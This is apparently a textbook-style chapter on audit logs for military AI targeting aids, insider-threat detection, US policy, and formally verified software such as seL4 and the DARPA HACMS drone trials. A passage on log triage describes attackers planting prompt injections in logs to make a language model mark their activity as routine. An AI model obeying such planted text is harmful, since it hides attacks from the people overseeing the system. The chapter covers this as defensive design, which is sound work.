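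The hash of the frame lets an investigator confirm that a picture found in storage is the one the detector received. It can't recreate a deleted picture, so the Army has to keep the frames that led to suggestions for as long as it keeps the log. The log also needs the patrol report's version number, since someone may have edited the report before anyone investigates. It has to record a language model's output word for word, because these models usually choose words partly at random and may answer the same question differently.

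The detector computes the confidence score from the picture. A score of 0.87 can be read as an 87% probability that the suggestion is correct only if tests have found that about 87% of suggestions with that score are correct. Tests on summer photographs are weak evidence of how reliable the scores are in snow.

Rejected suggestions are as important to keep as accepted ones. If another unit strikes the trailer an hour later, the log entry shows that the Army already had a reason to doubt the target. Rejections also give commanders a rough test of whether officers are checking the suggestions. If officers accept 398 of 400 suggestions and take four seconds over each, they have probably stopped checking, although the detector could be very accurate. The software should ask officers for a reason whether they accept or reject a suggestion. Otherwise accepting takes less work, and only officers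 who overrule the software leave a written reason that others can criticise.

The suggestion also needs its own earlier entry, number 48,190 in the example. Otherwise a suggestion that nobody answered would leave no trace.

### What US policy asks for

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that this clause was new in the 2023 edition and linked it to the opacity of deep learning. The clause requires equipment that people can audit, but it doesn't require a log of each engagement. The directive also provides for collecting data from weapons after they enter service, under standards set by the Department's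 chief office for operational testing. This year's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. It covers a weapon's own functions for finding targets and pointing them out to an operator. But it probably doesn't cover a detector that has no weapon attached and only places suggestions on a brigade's map, even though those suggestions may lead to a strike.

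The rules may be changing. The same White House memorandum, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive and a policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "target selection data and logic", and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House draft gives the Department more discretion but would require guidelines for software that supports or recommends decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would cover the detector on the brigade's map. In the summer of 2026 Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would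 get through Congress.

The Army asks for more records of AI use than the Department does. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), a memo Garciga signed on 26 August 2025, tells the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs, repeated attempts and feedback in a traceable, auditable form. Ten days later, one of his subordinates reported that the NGC2 prototype kept no record of what users did. Garciga had told Breaking Defense (2025) that using an AI tool "doesn't absolve you" from the duty to keep records. For the same reason, Army officials blocked access to some earlier government chatbots, including one from the Air Force's research laboratory.

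But the memo was written to comply with records law and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. It therefore does not mention model versions or confidence scores, and an archive that satisfies it could be useless for catching an insider. It is also ambiguous about how much to keep, because one passage tells owners to retain all user interactions as official records and another tells them to work out which parts of each exchange qualify.

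The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which covers all federal agencies, requires less. An audit trail does not become a federal record merely by being kept inside an AI system, but it does if, for example, the agency extracts it and uses it in an investigation. Agencies may delete non-records without following an approved schedule. This is sensible for an employee's abandoned research questions, but a strike may come under investigation a year later, and by then the agency may have lawfully deleted the trail unless another rule required keeping it. The National Archives also mentions AI products that let each user switch the audit trail on or off, which offers no protection against an insider who switches it off.

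Models also write some of the software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Department instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test their code. If a coding model put the same flaw throughout the code it wrote, these records would show which military programs to check.

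### Making a changed entry visible

STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information* describes NIST's control AU-9, which requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert somebody when any of these happens. File permissions alone cannot protect logs, because an intruder with administrator rights can change the permissions and then the logs.

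A hash chain makes changes detectable. Let *e*₁, *e*₂, … be the entries and *H* a hash function. The software stores with each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

starting from a fixed *h*₀. Each value depends on its own entry and on the previous value, and so on every entry before it.

In a toy version, every entry is a number, *h*₀ = 0, and *H*(*a*, *b*) is the remainder when 7*a* + *b* is divided by 101. Suppose an intruder changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

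| Entry | Original content | Original chain | Changed content | Recomputed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 13 | **31** | 14 |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 42 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 60 | 51 |

If the intruder leaves the stored values alone, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 14 at the second entry, where the log has 13. If he changes that 13 to 14, the mismatch moves to the third entry. The toy function is easy to defeat because many different entries give the same remainder. SHA-256, a real hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

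An intruder who controls the machine can avoid any mismatch by recomputing the whole chain and storing 14, 42 and 51. An ordinary computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds, so the chain alone protects only against someone careless.

The defence is to keep a copy of the latest value where the intruder can't reach it. If headquarters received the value 2 after the fourth entry, a chain that now ends in 51 must be a forgery. The copy also exposes deletions. An intruder who deletes the fourth entry leaves a valid, shorter chain ending in 35, and only the value at headquarters shows that something is missing. Finding out which entry changed, or what it used to contain, requires a full copy of the log. Open Security Architecture lists two of NIST's stronger options, write-once storage media and a separate physical system for the log. NIST includes the separate system in its baseline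 for high-impact systems. The people who administer the server should not also administer the copy, or one technician could alter both.

The intruder can still forge the record of what he does between two copies. If the server sends its latest value every ten minutes, he has up to ten minutes to break in and rewrite the newest entries.

Checking one entry in a chain is slow because the checker needs every entry from that point to the latest value. A hash tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains, called the root. A log of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that one entry is in the log, its holder supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash from each round. At 32 bytes each, these 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The checker combines them with the entry in order and compares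 the result with the root.

This is useful in a coalition. Suppose a Dutch officer asks the Americans to prove that their log records a warning sent to his unit. They can show him that entry and 20 hashes, and he can check them against a root he received on the day of the warning. He learns nothing useful about the other million entries. Web browsers already rely on public logs with this structure to catch fraudulent website certificates.

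The remaining technique is to erase keys after use, which helps when a device has no contact with headquarters. The device and headquarters start with a shared secret key *K*₀. The device seals each entry with a number that nobody can compute without the current key. It then replaces the key with *K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ), where *H* is a one-way function, and erases the old one. An enemy who captures the device after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 and can forge everything from there on. But he can't reverse *H* to find the earlier keys, so he can't alter the first 500 entries without invalidating their seals. Headquarters can recompute every key from *K*₀ and check every seal.

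The entries the attacker cannot forge include those made during the break-in, which are usually the most informative. The method works only if old keys are really erased, and flash memory often keeps copies of data after a program has deleted it, so the keys should be kept in a dedicated security chip. The attacker can also delete entries from the end of the log. Since headquarters also holds *K*₀, it could have forged the seals, so a shared key cannot provide the "irrefutable evidence" that AU-10 requires. That requires a digital signature made with a key held only on the user's smart card, and even then the user can claim that somebody borrowed the card.

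These techniques protect an entry only after the software has written it, so they don't help if the entry was false from the start. A compromised map application could record that the lieutenant approved a target she never saw, and the chain would preserve the false entry. The reference monitor should therefore write the log, since it already checks every request.

### Tablets, storage and the secrecy of the log

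A disconnected tablet has to keep its own log and upload it later. The full log may be large, but the latest value of its hash chain is only 32 bytes, so the tablet can attach it to short radio messages it already sends. Headquarters then has this value days before the entries arrive. When the tablet reconnects, the server verifies that the uploaded entries produce the values it received earlier. Each entry should record both the tablet's time and the time the server received it, because the tablet's clock may be wrong.

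If a tablet never reconnects, headquarters never receives its unsent log entries and cannot tell whether the enemy has destroyed the tablet, the enemy has captured it or its battery is flat. The safe course is to treat a long silence as a possible capture, revoke the tablet's account and assume that the enemy has read whatever it stored.

Text logs take little storage. If a division produces 2 million entries a day at 2 kilobytes each, the log grows by 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. Video takes much more. A drone sending 5 megabits a second produces 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 50 drones flying ten hours a day produce over a terabyte daily. Keeping only the frames on which a detector reported something, plus a few seconds on either side, would reduce this. It would preserve nearly everything needed to investigate a wrong target, but would discard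 the footage needed to investigate a missed one. Keeping a random sample of the other frames would at least let testers estimate how often the detector misses targets.

A log can also fill up, especially if an attacker floods it with harmless events to push out the evidence. An office computer could stop working until somebody frees space, but a Patriot battery should not stop for that reason. A better design reserves space for consequential events, such as approvals and strike requests, and overwrites routine events first.

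The log is a valuable target. Under the combination rule, one photograph makes the record of the lieutenant's rejection SECRET and for Americans only. A log of everything would soon carry the strictest label in the division, and very few people would be cleared to review it. To help with this, the software can split each entry, giving the time, user, document number and outcome a lower label and encrypting the prompt, picture and answer separately under keys for each compartment. A reviewer who cannot read the files could still notice that a clerk opened 400 of them.

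Even the outer layer of the log is revealing in bulk, since a spy among the reviewers could notice a jump in questions about one river crossing. Open Security Architecture repeats NIST's warning that an audit trail may reveal personal information, particularly if it records inputs or when people work. Soldiers' prompts to an assistant will contain casualties' names and complaints about superiors. The Army's records memo tells personnel to minimise data collection to protect privacy, and tells system owners to capture every prompt. Both demands are reasonable, but a system owner can meet them together only by using access rules to control who may read the log and by recording who reads it.

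### Finding one spy among two million events

NIST's control for reviewing logs, AU-6, leaves the important decisions to each organisation. According to FedRAMP, the organisation must review its logs for unusual activity and report the findings, but it chooses how often to review them, what counts as unusual and who receives the reports. In the red-team tests of 2012 to 2017 where operators never opened their logs, either nobody had set such rules or nobody had followed them.

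People can't read 2 million entries a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. The simplest software uses fixed rules, such as an alert whenever anyone copies more than 100 files to a removable disk. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or job and scores each new action by how far it departs from that. If supply clerks open an average of 30 files a day, with a standard deviation of 8, a clerk who opens 90 is (90 − 30) / 8 = 7.5 standard deviations above the average, and the software raises an alert. Teixeira's reading would probably have stood out among technicians in this way.

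War makes normal behaviour hard to define. On the first night of an offensive, many users open files they have never opened before, which makes a spy harder to notice. An AI agent that reads twenty reports in a second under a captain's account looks like a thief if the software compares it with people, so it needs a separate profile. An insider can also stay within his profile by stealing slowly, such as three files a day for a year.

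The rarity of real attacks causes even more trouble. Take an invented example with generous assumptions. A division's systems generate 2 million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. It then produces

- real alerts: 0.99 × 20 ≈ 20
- false alerts: 0.01 × 1,999,980 ≈ 20,000.

Only about 1 alert in 1,000 points to a real attack. At five minutes an alert, checking them would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 analysts working full time. An automatic response, like the quarantine of an application in the recent NGC2 test, would save the analysts' time, but with this many false alarms it would block about 1,000 harmless actions for every attack it stopped.

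Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 1 in 100,000. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result. For half the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the example assumes.

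The share of a detector's alerts that are correct depends partly on how common abnormal events are. In 2017 Min Du and colleagues tested DeepLog, a neural network that learns the usual order of messages in a log, on records from a large file-storage system. It caught 96% of the abnormal sequences and wrongly flagged 833 of about 553,000 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.15%. About 3% of the sequences in the test were abnormal, so 95% of its alerts were correct. If only 1 sequence in 100,000 were abnormal and both rates stayed the same, about 1 alert in 160 would be correct. The abnormal sequences in the test were also system faults, and intruders who try to hide their activity may be harder to detect.

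Aaron Tuor and colleagues, also in 2017, tested insider detection directly, using simulated office records with planted culprits. Their best model placed the culprits' activity at the 95.5th percentile of suspicion on average. That is far better than chance, but about 4.5% of all activity still looked more suspicious. In a division of 15,000 people with one score each per day, some 670 people would typically rank ahead of the insider. Neither test used military data, and a real insider has the advantage of knowing roughly what his colleagues do.

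Some changes in method help more than a better detector would. One is to judge each person's whole day instead of single events. Suppose the 20 malicious events come from 2 people among 10,000, and the detector works as well on a person's day as it did on one event. It then raises about 100 false alerts and 2 real ones, so about 1 alert in 50 is real, and a small team can check them all. Another change is to add a second, independent test. If it had the same error rates, it would cut the original 20,000 false alerts to 200 and keep nearly all the real ones, so about 1 alert in 11 would be real. Two detectors that read the same log tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test should use different information, such as door records or the duty roster.

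Decoy files raise the base rate of misuse among the accesses that security staff investigate. Staff can plant a fake report from an informant that nobody has any reason to open, so that almost any access to it deserves attention. An AI assistant can cause false alarms, however, if its search retrieves the decoy for a captain who has a legitimate question about informants. The retrieval software should therefore exclude decoys, so that only someone browsing the files directly, or a thief copying everything, will access one.

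A language model could also sort the alerts. But logs contain text that attackers wrote, including captured documents and failed login names, so an enemy could plant a prompt injection there to make the model mark his activity as routine. The model can safely reorder the queue, provided it cannot close alerts and people still check a random sample of those it ranked last.

### What a log can prove about a strike

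If the lieutenant had accepted the suggestion and the trailer had belonged to a farmer who died in the strike, investigators would learn from the log which frame the detector received, that it reported a rocket launcher with a score of 0.87, and that the officer had a photograph available. They would not learn why the detector classified the trailer as a launcher, because nobody can work that out from its weights.

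Investigators could still experiment if the Army had kept the detector's exact weights. They could cover parts of the frame and run the detector again. If hiding the trailer's raised bed cut the score from 0.87 to 0.20, the bed must have influenced the score. To learn whether the training pictures contained too few trailers, someone would have to examine those pictures too. With a language model, investigators can remove one retrieved document at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. Testing 20 documents takes 20 runs, plus 190 more if pairs of documents might have acted together, and each run must be repeated several times because the wording varies by chance. Asking the model for its reasons can't replace these tests, because its explanation is another output and may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation. The directive's requirement that relevant personnel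 be able to explain the technology is therefore harder to meet than its requirement that they be able to audit it.

The log gives better evidence about users than about models. It shows what an officer had on her screen, what she opened and how long she took. An officer who approved a strike in four seconds without opening the photograph is more to blame than one who studied it and was deceived. But the log does not record what an officer was thinking, and the reason she typed may be an excuse.

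The log also doesn't contain a standard for judging the lieutenant. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. An investigator may therefore know that the lieutenant took 42 seconds but have no rule for deciding whether that was enough.

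The Department has reason to want such evidence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, mentions the Department's investigation of a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Good logs could settle whether a model played any part in choosing that target. They would show when anyone last updated the building's description, who or what proposed the target, and which pictures the approving officer opened. Without such records, outsiders have only the Department's general assurance that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. A log that recorded only "approved" would be consistent with that assurance even if the officer had approved the target without looking at it.

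Audit logs may soon contain fewer human actions. The Department's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. Under such a system, a person's decision often consists of not intervening, which a log of actions alone would miss. The log would also need to record which person the system showed the planned strike to, whether the button to stop it worked, and how many seconds that person had to use it.

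Just Security gives an example in which even a complete log would leave responsibility unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and the swarm hunts for individual tanks nearby. If the swarm then breaks the laws of war, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Under the directive, a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so the commander's approval did not cover every tank in the area. The directive also requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement as its commander intended to stop or ask an operator. The log could show whether the swarm asked an operator and how it classified a given tank as part of the formation. Lawyers would still have to decide whether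 a scattered formation is the same target.

Sometimes the facts of an attack are disputed and no trustworthy log exists to settle them. A United Nations report in 2021 described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. According to Just Security, the drones engaged without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. A record of who selected each target, and when, would have settled the question. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys any log on board, and without a data link it cannot transmit the log beforehand. The launch station can still record the drone's target list and settings at takeoff. The side that launched the drone keeps that record and may have good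 reasons not to publish it. An outside body could check the record for later changes only if it had received the record's hash before the strike.

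## Formal verification of operating systems and vehicle software

Access control and audit logs both depend on the operating system. An attacker who controls it can read a report without going through the reference monitor and write anything into the log. Common operating systems have millions of lines of code, and a single mistake may give an attacker control. Researchers have proved that one much smaller system contains no such mistakes, given certain assumptions, and have used it to protect a drone and a helicopter.

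### The parts of a proof

Suppose a tablet's radio software copies each incoming message into a buffer, an area of memory with room for 64 bytes. Each message states its own length, `len`. Two lines of C, the language of most operating systems, do the work:

```
if (len > 64) len = 64;
copy(buffer, message, len);
```

The specification might be that no message, whatever its length or contents, makes the software change memory outside the buffer. Testers could never check every message, since 64 bytes can hold about 10¹⁵⁴ different contents. A proof needs only two cases. If `len` is more than 64, the first line reduces it to 64, and otherwise it is already 64 or less. Either way, the copy writes at most 64 bytes, so it stays inside the buffer.

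This argument is wrong for many real programs because it assumes that `len` is never negative. In C, `len` may be a signed number, and an attacker can send a message with a stated length of −1. The first line does not change −1 because it is not more than 64. On a 32-bit processor, the copying function then reads the same 32 bits as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295 and writes far past the buffer. A proof therefore needs a model of the code, which is a mathematical description of what each line does on a real machine, including how the machine stores numbers. With an accurate model, the second case fails, and the engineer finds the flaw while trying to finish the proof.

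A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Engineers write the main steps and leave routine ones to automatic solvers, which have become much faster. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a test in which the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same 2011 computer. Because the assistant rejects any invalid step, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they still have to trust the checker and judge whether the specification is right.

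Every proof also rests on assumptions about what lies outside the model, such as the processor or the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions. Fisher and her co-authors describe how John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In the part that the proof did cover, the group used six years of processor time and found none of the errors it had found in every other compiler. An assumption can also become false later, as one did when crews ran the Patriot for 100 hours instead of a few.

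### From specification to binary

A microkernel is a good candidate for proof because it is small and everything above it depends on it. The best-known verified microkernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. A group at NICTA, an Australian research centre later renamed Data61, designed seL4 and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Programs running on the seL4 kernel can reach memory, devices and each other only through capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to an object with a set of rights to use it. If a map application has a capability to send messages to the radio driver but none for the memory that holds the encryption keys, it can use the radio but cannot refer to the keys. The kernel checks the capability at every request, so it acts as a reference monitor for all the software running on it.

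The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, which Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) sets out.

| Description | Content |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it |
| C code | The program that engineers wrote |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs |

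One description refines another if everything it can do is something the other can also do. For seL4 this gives a chain:

behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(executable specification) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification).

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, uses the scheduler, which decides which program thread runs next, to illustrate the gap between the abstract specification and the C code. In simplified form, the specification takes a few lines and lets the scheduler choose any thread that is ready to run, or run the idle thread. The C version takes hundreds of lines spread over several functions. The proof shows that the C code picks only threads that the specification allows.

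To prove one link of the chain, the team defines which abstract states represent which concrete ones. The team then shows that whenever *s* represents the concrete state *s*′ and the C code takes a step from *s*′ to *t*′, the specification allows a step from *s* to some *t* that represents *t*′. If the initial states match and every step preserves the match, the match holds for runs of any length.

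Refinement lets engineers prove a property once, on the short specification, and know that it also holds for the code. If no behaviour of the abstract specification lets the map application overwrite the keys, no behaviour of the C code does either. The same reasoning rules out buffer overflows and most other mistakes that attackers exploit in C programs. The final proof, from C to binary, means that engineers do not have to trust the compiler. When Klein and colleagues wrote, that proof existed only for ARMv7 processors.

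The team then proved two security properties relative to an access control policy, which lists what each component may do to the others. Authority confinement means that no component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it. Integrity means that a kernel call on behalf of a component changes only objects that the policy lets that component modify. Suppose the policy lets a camera program do nothing to other components except send messages to the map application. Even if its code is hostile, the camera program can change only itself, the map application's message buffer and a record of whether the map application is waiting or running.

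### Two programs and a secret

Confidentiality is harder to define, because information can leak without a forbidden read. The standard definition, noninterference, compares two runs of the same system.

Suppose a tablet runs a program R, which holds informant reports, and a map application M, and the policy allows no information to pass from R to M. Let view(*s*) be everything M can observe in state *s*, such as its own memory and the kernel's replies to its requests. Noninterference holds if, for any two starting states *s* and *t* and any number of steps *n*,

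view(*s*) = view(*t*) implies view(*s* after *n* steps) = view(*t* after *n* steps),

however much R's data and actions differ between the runs. M cannot learn anything about R, because nothing R has or does makes a difference to what M sees.

Now suppose both programs draw memory from a shared pool of 100 free pages, and a spy wrote part of R. R can send a 1 by taking all 100 pages or a 0 by taking none. Once a second, M requests a page, which the kernel refuses if the bit is 1 and grants if it is 0. M returns any page it gets. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so integrity holds, but M's results depend on what R does, so noninterference fails. A ten-digit grid reference takes 34 bits, so R could leak the location of an informant's house in about half a minute. If the system designer assigns 50 pages to each program in advance, M's results depend only on its own use, and the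 leak disappears.

According to Klein and colleagues, the seL4 proof covers hidden storage channels of this kind inside the kernel, provided engineers configure the system more strictly than integrity alone requires. The proof uses an "intransitive" form of the definition, in which the policy can name an intermediary. R could then send reports to a program that removes the sources and forwards the rest to M, with no direct path from R to M.

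Refinement preserves integrity more easily than noninterference. If the specification lets the kernel answer some request with either 0 or 1, code that always answers with R's secret bit refines the specification but leaks the secret. The specification therefore must not leave open any choice that M could observe.

The proof does not cover timing channels. R can signal to M by filling the processor's cache, a small fast memory that both programs use, because M can measure that its own reads have become slower. If R sent one bit every hundredth of a second this way, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds. Engineers have to close such channels by other means, such as running R and M on separate processors.

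### What else the proof leaves out

The proof assumes correct hardware. Rockwell Collins names two attacks that exploit the hardware instead of software defects. Rowhammer flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. A cold boot attack recovers data from a computer's memory just after shutdown, which is a real danger for a captured tablet. Some devices, such as fast network cards, also write directly into memory, bypassing the processor's protection. A special circuit can restrict their access, and the researchers wrote a formal specification of the ARM version but did not include it in the verification.

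Even a perfect kernel will enforce a bad policy. A system the size of a drone's mission computer contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could give the camera program access to the keys. To reduce this risk, the seL4 team built CAmkES, a tool in which engineers describe the components and the connections between them. CAmkES generates the detailed configuration and a proof that it allows only the connections they described. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof for the program that sets up this configuration at start-up covers a detailed model of the program, not its actual code, and that the proofs for communication code cover only one of several kinds of connection.

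### The price of a proof, and of keeping it

Klein and colleagues put the design and coding of seL4 at 2 person-years and all the proofs specific to it at 18. A comparable kernel without proofs took 6 person-years, so the verified kernel took about 3.3 times as much work. A method they cite estimates that certifying the same amount of code at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, would take more than 45.9 person-years. The proofs took less than half that, though the comparison comes from seL4's developers and counts only the work specific to seL4. Fisher and her co-authors count 11 person-years for proving the kernel correct and another 9 for research on the tools.

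The first complete proof, in 2009, was about 200,000 lines long. Fisher and her co-authors report about 480,000 lines, presumably because of later additions. That is roughly 50 lines of proof for every line of C.

Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines is 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, the 87,000 lines of mission software on one of DARPA's test helicopters would take 200 person-years, and a battlefield system of 10 million lines about 23,000. Some kinds of software take less work to verify. The CompCert compiler took three person-years, and its code and proof total 42,000 lines. Fisher and her co-authors suggest two reasons. A compiler's specification fits in a sentence (the output must do what the input does), while nobody can state concisely what a correct kernel does. A compiler also works in separate passes, each with its own proof, but the parts of a microkernel all depend on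 one another. Experts in formal methods were also scarce, with a 2006 estimate putting their number at fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

Speed was less of a problem. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on an unverified rival.

A proof applies to one version of the code, so every change may break it. According to Rockwell Collins, when researchers adapted seL4 to Intel processors, about half the code differed from the ARM version, and the changes affected nearly all the existing specifications and proofs. The team split the proofs into general and processor-specific parts so that the next adaptation could reuse more of them. When the project ended in 2017, the link between the executable specification and the C code for 64-bit Intel processors still contained unproven assumptions.

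Proofs of weaker properties take much less work to maintain. Facebook's Infer tool proves only that code is free of two kinds of error, null pointer errors and resource leaks. It checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes, and the programmer has to fix what it finds before the change is accepted. An army could sensibly run checks like these on every release and reserve full proofs for code that seldom changes, such as the kernel.

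### HACMS on a quadcopter

In 2012 DARPA, the Department of Defense's advanced research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to test whether formal methods could protect whole vehicles. The imagined attacker knew everything about the vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher and her co-authors, who ran the programme, explain that remote attacks are the ones that can hit many vehicles at once. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the demonstrations left out radio jamming.

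Researchers developed their tools on vehicles that everyone in the programme could examine, and specialists then applied the tools to military vehicles. For the aircraft, researchers used a small commercial quadcopter and specialists used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot.

Before the researchers changed anything, a red team spent six weeks attacking the vehicles, with full access to documents and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The quadcopter's maker had probably cared more about keeping the machine controllable at all times than about keeping strangers out. According to Klein and colleagues, the team gained enough control of the Little Bird in 2013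 to crash it or send it anywhere.

The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months, and the red team attacked the vehicles again at the end of each one. In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, gives the total as about 100,000 lines. The researchers wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language from the US company Galois that prevents memory errors such as the overflow in the radio example. "High-assurance" therefore meant much less here than it does for seL4, because a program without memory errors can still steer the vehicle the wrong way.

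The researchers also proved that the quadcopter as a whole discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and that any valid message that arrives eventually reaches the motor controller. The new version lacked some of the original's features and implemented about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation. The red team had six more weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

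The second phase was closer to military practice, where rewriting all the software is impractical. The researchers added a second computer that ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. They gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. The team destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

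A public demonstration in April 2017 showed how the partition protected the drone. On an insecure version of the software, attackers got into Linux through the Wi-Fi connection, replaced the encryption keys in memory with their own and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they searched for the keys but found only blank memory. They then crashed Linux with a program that kept copying itself, but the drone still responded to its operator, who restarted Linux within seconds.

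### The attack on the Little Bird

The Little Bird's mission computer handles routes, the camera and communication with the ground, while a separate flight computer keeps the aircraft in the air. Klein and colleagues stress that Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work of converting the mission computer. The engineers first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, then split it into several partitions, and finally rewrote the most important ones. Klein and colleagues estimate that, because engineers can reuse the existing proofs, a system suited to this method needs only person-weeks of new proof effort.

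On 9 February 2017, the converted helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, under two simulated attacks from the inside. In the first, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the data recorder's USB port posed as a keyboard and repeatedly typed the command to stow the camera. The attack worked on the old software, but on the new software seL4 kept the virus inside the data recorder's partition, where it could not reach the camera or the flight controls.

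For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software as a dishonest supplier might. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever the camera is pointed at, and the altered software led it off course for a time by reporting a point on a mountain outside the permitted area. A new geofence component, which compared the aircraft's position and speed with the boundary, stopped the helicopter before it crossed and made it hold its position. The attacks compromised the data recorder and the camera software, but neither endangered the flight.

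Much less of the helicopter had a proof behind it than the result might suggest.

| Part of the Little Bird | What ran there | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 on an Intel processor | Proof of the C code complete for ARM processors but not for Intel |
| Flight-related mission software and authentication of commands | Rewritten in Ivory | No memory errors; no general proof of correct behaviour |
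| Geofence | New component | Proof of correct behaviour, according to Fisher and her co-authors |
| Camera software and data recorder | Mostly old code on Linux | None; isolated by seL4 |
| Flight computer: navigation and input/output | Rewritten in Ivory, on a commercial operating system | No memory errors |
| Flight computer: inner control loop | Old C code | None beyond ordinary testing |

DARPA's case study claims that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. That is too strong for the helicopter, because Boeing had replaced its old processor with an Intel Core i7 to get newer hardware features that seL4 needed, and the proof for Intel processors was unfinished. The claim is closer to the truth for the quadcopter, whose mission computer had an ARM chip. Klein and colleagues are more careful, noting that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof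 of system security.

The red team's failure is still good evidence, especially because the proof does not cover everything. The team had the source code and six weeks, and its attacks also tested the parts the proof leaves out. But this was one team working for a limited time, and it mostly tried remote attacks. An enemy who captures a tablet or a crashed drone can open it and work on the hardware for months.

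Isolation does not ensure that a component's output is true. If an army ran an image detector in a partition, the kernel would keep a hijacked detector away from the flight controls and the keys, but it would still pass on a report that a farm trailer is a rocket launcher. The geofence worked because its designers could write a formula for a safe position, and nobody has a comparable formula for a rocket launcher.

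### PROVERS and the Reaper

DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a current 42-month programme, in three phases and again with a red team, that aims to make proof easier for ordinary engineers. It is meant to build tools that guide programmers towards software that is easy to verify and reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes.

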